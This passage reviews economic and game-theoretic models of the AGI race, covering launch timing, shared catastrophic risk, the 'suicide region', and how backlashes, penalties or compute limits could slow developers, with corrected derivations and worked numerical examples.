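Propositions 4 to 7 cover how the launch date changes if events become more frequent or more favorable, before launch (4 and 5) or after it (6 and 7). According to the paper, all four effects are ambiguous. One reason is that the frequency λ₁ covers both breakthroughs and backlashes, so raising it helps only if breakthroughs dominate. Even then, launch could come earlier or later, because profit would reach a given threshold sooner, but faster growth and larger swings also make waiting more valuable, which raises the threshold. More frequent events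 after launch make an early launch more attractive if most of the news is good and less attractive if most of it is bad.

The paper's derivative also has a minus sign where it needs a plus, so a higher threshold can appear to shorten the wait when it should always lengthen it. This happens only under a condition stated in the paper, which can hold only if the threshold is less than about 0.28 of an average breakthrough away. In the example, the threshold is nearly eight average breakthroughs away, so the condition fails.

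The error also explains why the text and formula of Proposition 6 contradict each other. According to the text, more frequent events after launch may bring the launch forward if good events dominate. The formula has the opposite sign, which would mean a later launch. Correcting the derivative makes the formula match the text.

### Whether private companies can afford AGI

From this model, Gries and Naudé conclude that AGI will take too long and cost too much for most private entrepreneurs. They expect that a government, or a very large company such as Google or Alibaba, will build it if anyone does. But they don't estimate the size or frequency of breakthroughs and backlashes, or the cost of research, and depending on those values, the same equations could give a wait of 5 years or 500 years.

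Bilkic, Gries and Naudé had already used such a model to reach the same conclusion about radical innovation in general, arguing in *The Radical Innovation Investment Decision Refined* that it may often take too long or cost too much for private investors. In a 2024 book chapter, *Investing in Artificial Intelligence*, Naudé, Gries and Dimitri return to the question of how much companies would have to invest in AGI, and for how long.

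In this example, the answer depends heavily on the inputs. At 5% interest, research costing $1 billion a year adds up to about $53 billion after 26 years and $250 billion after 52. Either sum would be far beyond the means of an ordinary start-up. But TheZvi estimates that Anthropic alone has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, so sums of this size don't rule out private companies that can attract enough outside money.

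Private companies lead the field in 2026. In September, the White House announced a safety accord with six companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The prediction was right about Google and the need for a great deal of money. It was less accurate about governments, none of which has a comparable model of its own, and it did not include the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic, which began as start-ups and are now among the leaders.

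They got there partly because they could earn money before reaching AGI. The model has a single launch, with costs before it and profits after it. Real developers sell each generation of models while they work on the next, and investors can judge the company by those sales. A backlash against today's products can therefore cut funding for AGI research, an effect the model leaves out.

Gries and Naudé also see a use for the threat of a backlash. Governments could threaten a developer's profits after launch to persuade it to wait until its system is good enough. This should work on a company with no rivals, because a risk that applies only after launch raises the profit at which launching makes sense. A company with a rival has less reason to wait, because the rival may launch first.

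### Tan's race between two developers

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players, companies or countries, that could each launch AGI. Launching costs I. With probability π the system is safe and creates a value of V, of which the leader keeps 1 − S and the follower gets S. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D, whichever of them launched it. The expected payoffs are

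Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player prefers to lead when the first payoff is larger than the second. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it cancels. The launch threshold is therefore I/[(1 − 2S)π], which doesn't depend on how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose launching costs $100 billion, the system has a 90% chance of being safe and the winner takes everything, so S = 0.

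| Value of safe AGI at which | Catastrophe costs each player $5 trillion | Catastrophe costs each player $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Leading becomes better than following | $111 billion | $111 billion |
| The leader breaks even | $667 billion | $1,222 billion |
| The two players together break even | $1,222 billion | $2,333 billion |

If safe AGI is worth $200 billion and a catastrophe would cost each player $5 trillion, the leader expects to lose $420 billion and the follower $500 billion. Each would rather lead, although both would be better off if nobody launched. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region", which widens as the losses from a catastrophe increase.

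The paper misstates when the region exists. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) gives the correct condition, D > IS/[(1 − 2S)(1 − π)]. If the follower receives nothing (S = 0), any risk of catastrophe is enough for the region to exist. If the follower receives a quarter of the value (S = 0.25) and AGI is 90% likely to be safe (π = 0.9), each player's loss from a catastrophe (D) must be more than five times the cost of launching (I).

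A warning shot, meaning a serious accident that falls short of catastrophe, might convince both players that D is larger than they thought. Since D cancels, Tan expects them to keep racing. The accident could speed them up if each trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. For example, a player might believe that its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's 85%. If a catastrophe would cost it $1 trillion, its launch threshold falls from $111 billion to $56 billion. At $2 trillion, it would launch a system with no commercial value to keep the rival from going first.

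However, an accident can also change beliefs about π. If both players come to think the system is only 50% likely to be safe, the threshold rises from $111 billion to $200 billion, because the winner is less likely to benefit from the prize. An accident that makes AI seem unreliable could therefore delay a launch even when one that only makes failure seem worse does not.

A warning shot could also work by provoking a backlash. Suppose the backlash led to a law that made whoever launched an unsafe system forfeit $1 trillion. Only the leader would pay this, so it wouldn't cancel out, and the threshold would double to $222 billion. Tan calculates that a penalty of 2D would make a private player as cautious as the two players' joint interest requires. Nobody could post that much collateral for a catastrophe on this scale, but smaller penalties would still help.

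The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one player doesn't launch, the other will launch at once, with the same risk. If the rival would also wait, not launching has a payoff of zero, and the catastrophe counts in full. Tan partly agrees, saying that players who could verify that a rival was years from launching would have time for safety work, though they might sprint again near the end.

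The nuclear standoff, the paper's contrasting example, shows the same thing. A country that doesn't strike first normally survives, so a more destructive war makes striking less attractive. Tan also contrasts the result with a model from the research organization RAND, in which both sides can settle on safe development if a catastrophe would cost more than the first mover stands to gain. In RAND's model, the players choose whether to cooperate before the race starts. RAND expects incentives to keep favoring speed until the players have ways to coordinate.

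### When shared danger restrains a race

A race has to be modelled differently when developers can see and respond to what the others are doing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each develop more powerful technology until they decide to stop for good. More advanced technology raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built.

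Each firm weighs the percentage gain in profit from further development against the risk of disaster. If further development would raise its profit by 8% a year and carry a 5% yearly risk, the firm continues even if its rival stops. If the risk is 10%, it prefers to stop, as long as its rival stops too. When each firm can see immediately whether the other has stopped, neither goes past the point where the yearly risk equals the yearly percentage gain in profit.

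Both firms may keep going until disaster strikes if each would learn only slowly that the other had stopped, or if each suspects that the other will never stop. Somewhat faster detection can at first make an early stop less likely, because each firm then finds it worthwhile to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh cite a public example of this coordination problem. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both favored a pause if every competitor joined, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei doubted that anyone could enforce one.

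A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can pause and start again while safety research advances at a steady speed. The firms always race when the danger is low, may race or keep pace with safety research when it is intermediate, and can't sustain a permanent race when it is high. This is nearly the opposite of Tan's result, because in this model a leader that pauses lowers the danger, and its rival can respond.

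Suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both firms advance at full speed, and safety research moves half as fast. If exceeding the safe level adds a constant yearly risk of disaster, both firms do better by slowing to the pace of safety research once that risk exceeds 5%. One of them may still be tempted to go faster, especially if it can hide its progress. A backlash that led to inspections or prompt disclosure of new capabilities could therefore slow development without reducing either firm's profits.

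In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms, the industry shifts resources toward speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. The reason is similar to Tan's. A firm that drops out would still suffer any catastrophe, so it "may as well participate", as Dziuda puts it in a UChicago Harris article (2026).

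### A backlash against one developer, or against all

Gan offers the most useful numbers for comparing the two. In Gan's model, three developers choose how much of their computing to use for making AI more capable. Each wants to be the first to get through a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. All three share the risk of catastrophe, and the winner gains an extra prize.

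| Situation | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One almost stops, and its rivals respond | 35% (rivals) | 20 months (rivals) | 57% |
| Only two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three race for a prize two-thirds smaller | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

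The 20-month figure for the rivals follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and isn't a measurement. The model is also very sensitive to its assumptions. With four developers instead of three, each would spend 95% of its computing on capability research, so the order of the results is more informative than the exact figures.

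A backlash that nearly stops one of three developers delays the first arrival of AGI by only about two months. Whether rivals also slow down depends on the size of the prize. Gan finds that they may speed up in response to modest restraint by one developer if the prize is small relative to what every surviving developer keeps. Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors are more hopeful. According to UChicago Harris, rivals should slow down if one firm can credibly commit to more safety.

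A law that restricts one developer is more credible than that developer's promise to hold back, because the company can't easily reverse it. But Anthropic did not follow when OpenAI held back some of its training in the summer of 2026, which gives little support to the hope that rivals would slow down too. That interruption was temporary, so it doesn't show how rivals would respond to a lasting restriction.

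Driving one developer out of the race has a larger effect in Gan's model. The remaining two have fewer competitors, and each bears more of the danger it creates, so takeoff lengthens by about ten months. The calculation assumes that they don't acquire the departing company's computing power. In practice they probably would, along with many of its researchers, which would shorten the delay.

A backlash against the whole industry may also fail to slow the race. If it cut every developer's profits by 30%, regardless of who was ahead, the gain from being ahead would be the same proportion of total profits as before. Developers in Gan's model and in *Racing to Ruin* would choose the same speed, because they weigh percentage gains against the risk of disaster. To slow the race, the backlash would have to fall more heavily on the most advanced AI systems, for example through a tax on the winner's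 profits or a ban on selling systems above a certain capability.

The same percentage loss matters more when developers face large fixed costs. In Tan's example, if safe AGI were worth $200 billion and a backlash halved that, its value would fall below the $111 billion threshold and neither player would launch. But if the launch provoked public anger that cost each player the same fixed sum, the loss would cancel out of their decisions, just as the catastrophe does. Developers who fear that a rival's scandal will hurt them anyway have little reason to hold back to avoid one.

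In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, restricting computing power, as moratoriums on data centers do, always delays the expected arrival of AGI but doesn't always reduce the danger. When few firms compete, more resources let each firm devote more to safety as well as speed, so a shortage can make the eventual AGI less safe. When many firms compete, a shortage lowers the risk. The number of competing firms therefore matters to opponents of data centers who want AI to be safer and not only slower.

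In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms that care less about future profits are more likely to race. A backlash could therefore encourage racing if it leads developers to expect a ban within a few years whatever they do, because they would have less future profit to lose in a disaster. They would have more reason to slow down if they expected a ban only in response to dangerous behavior, because restraint could then protect their profits.
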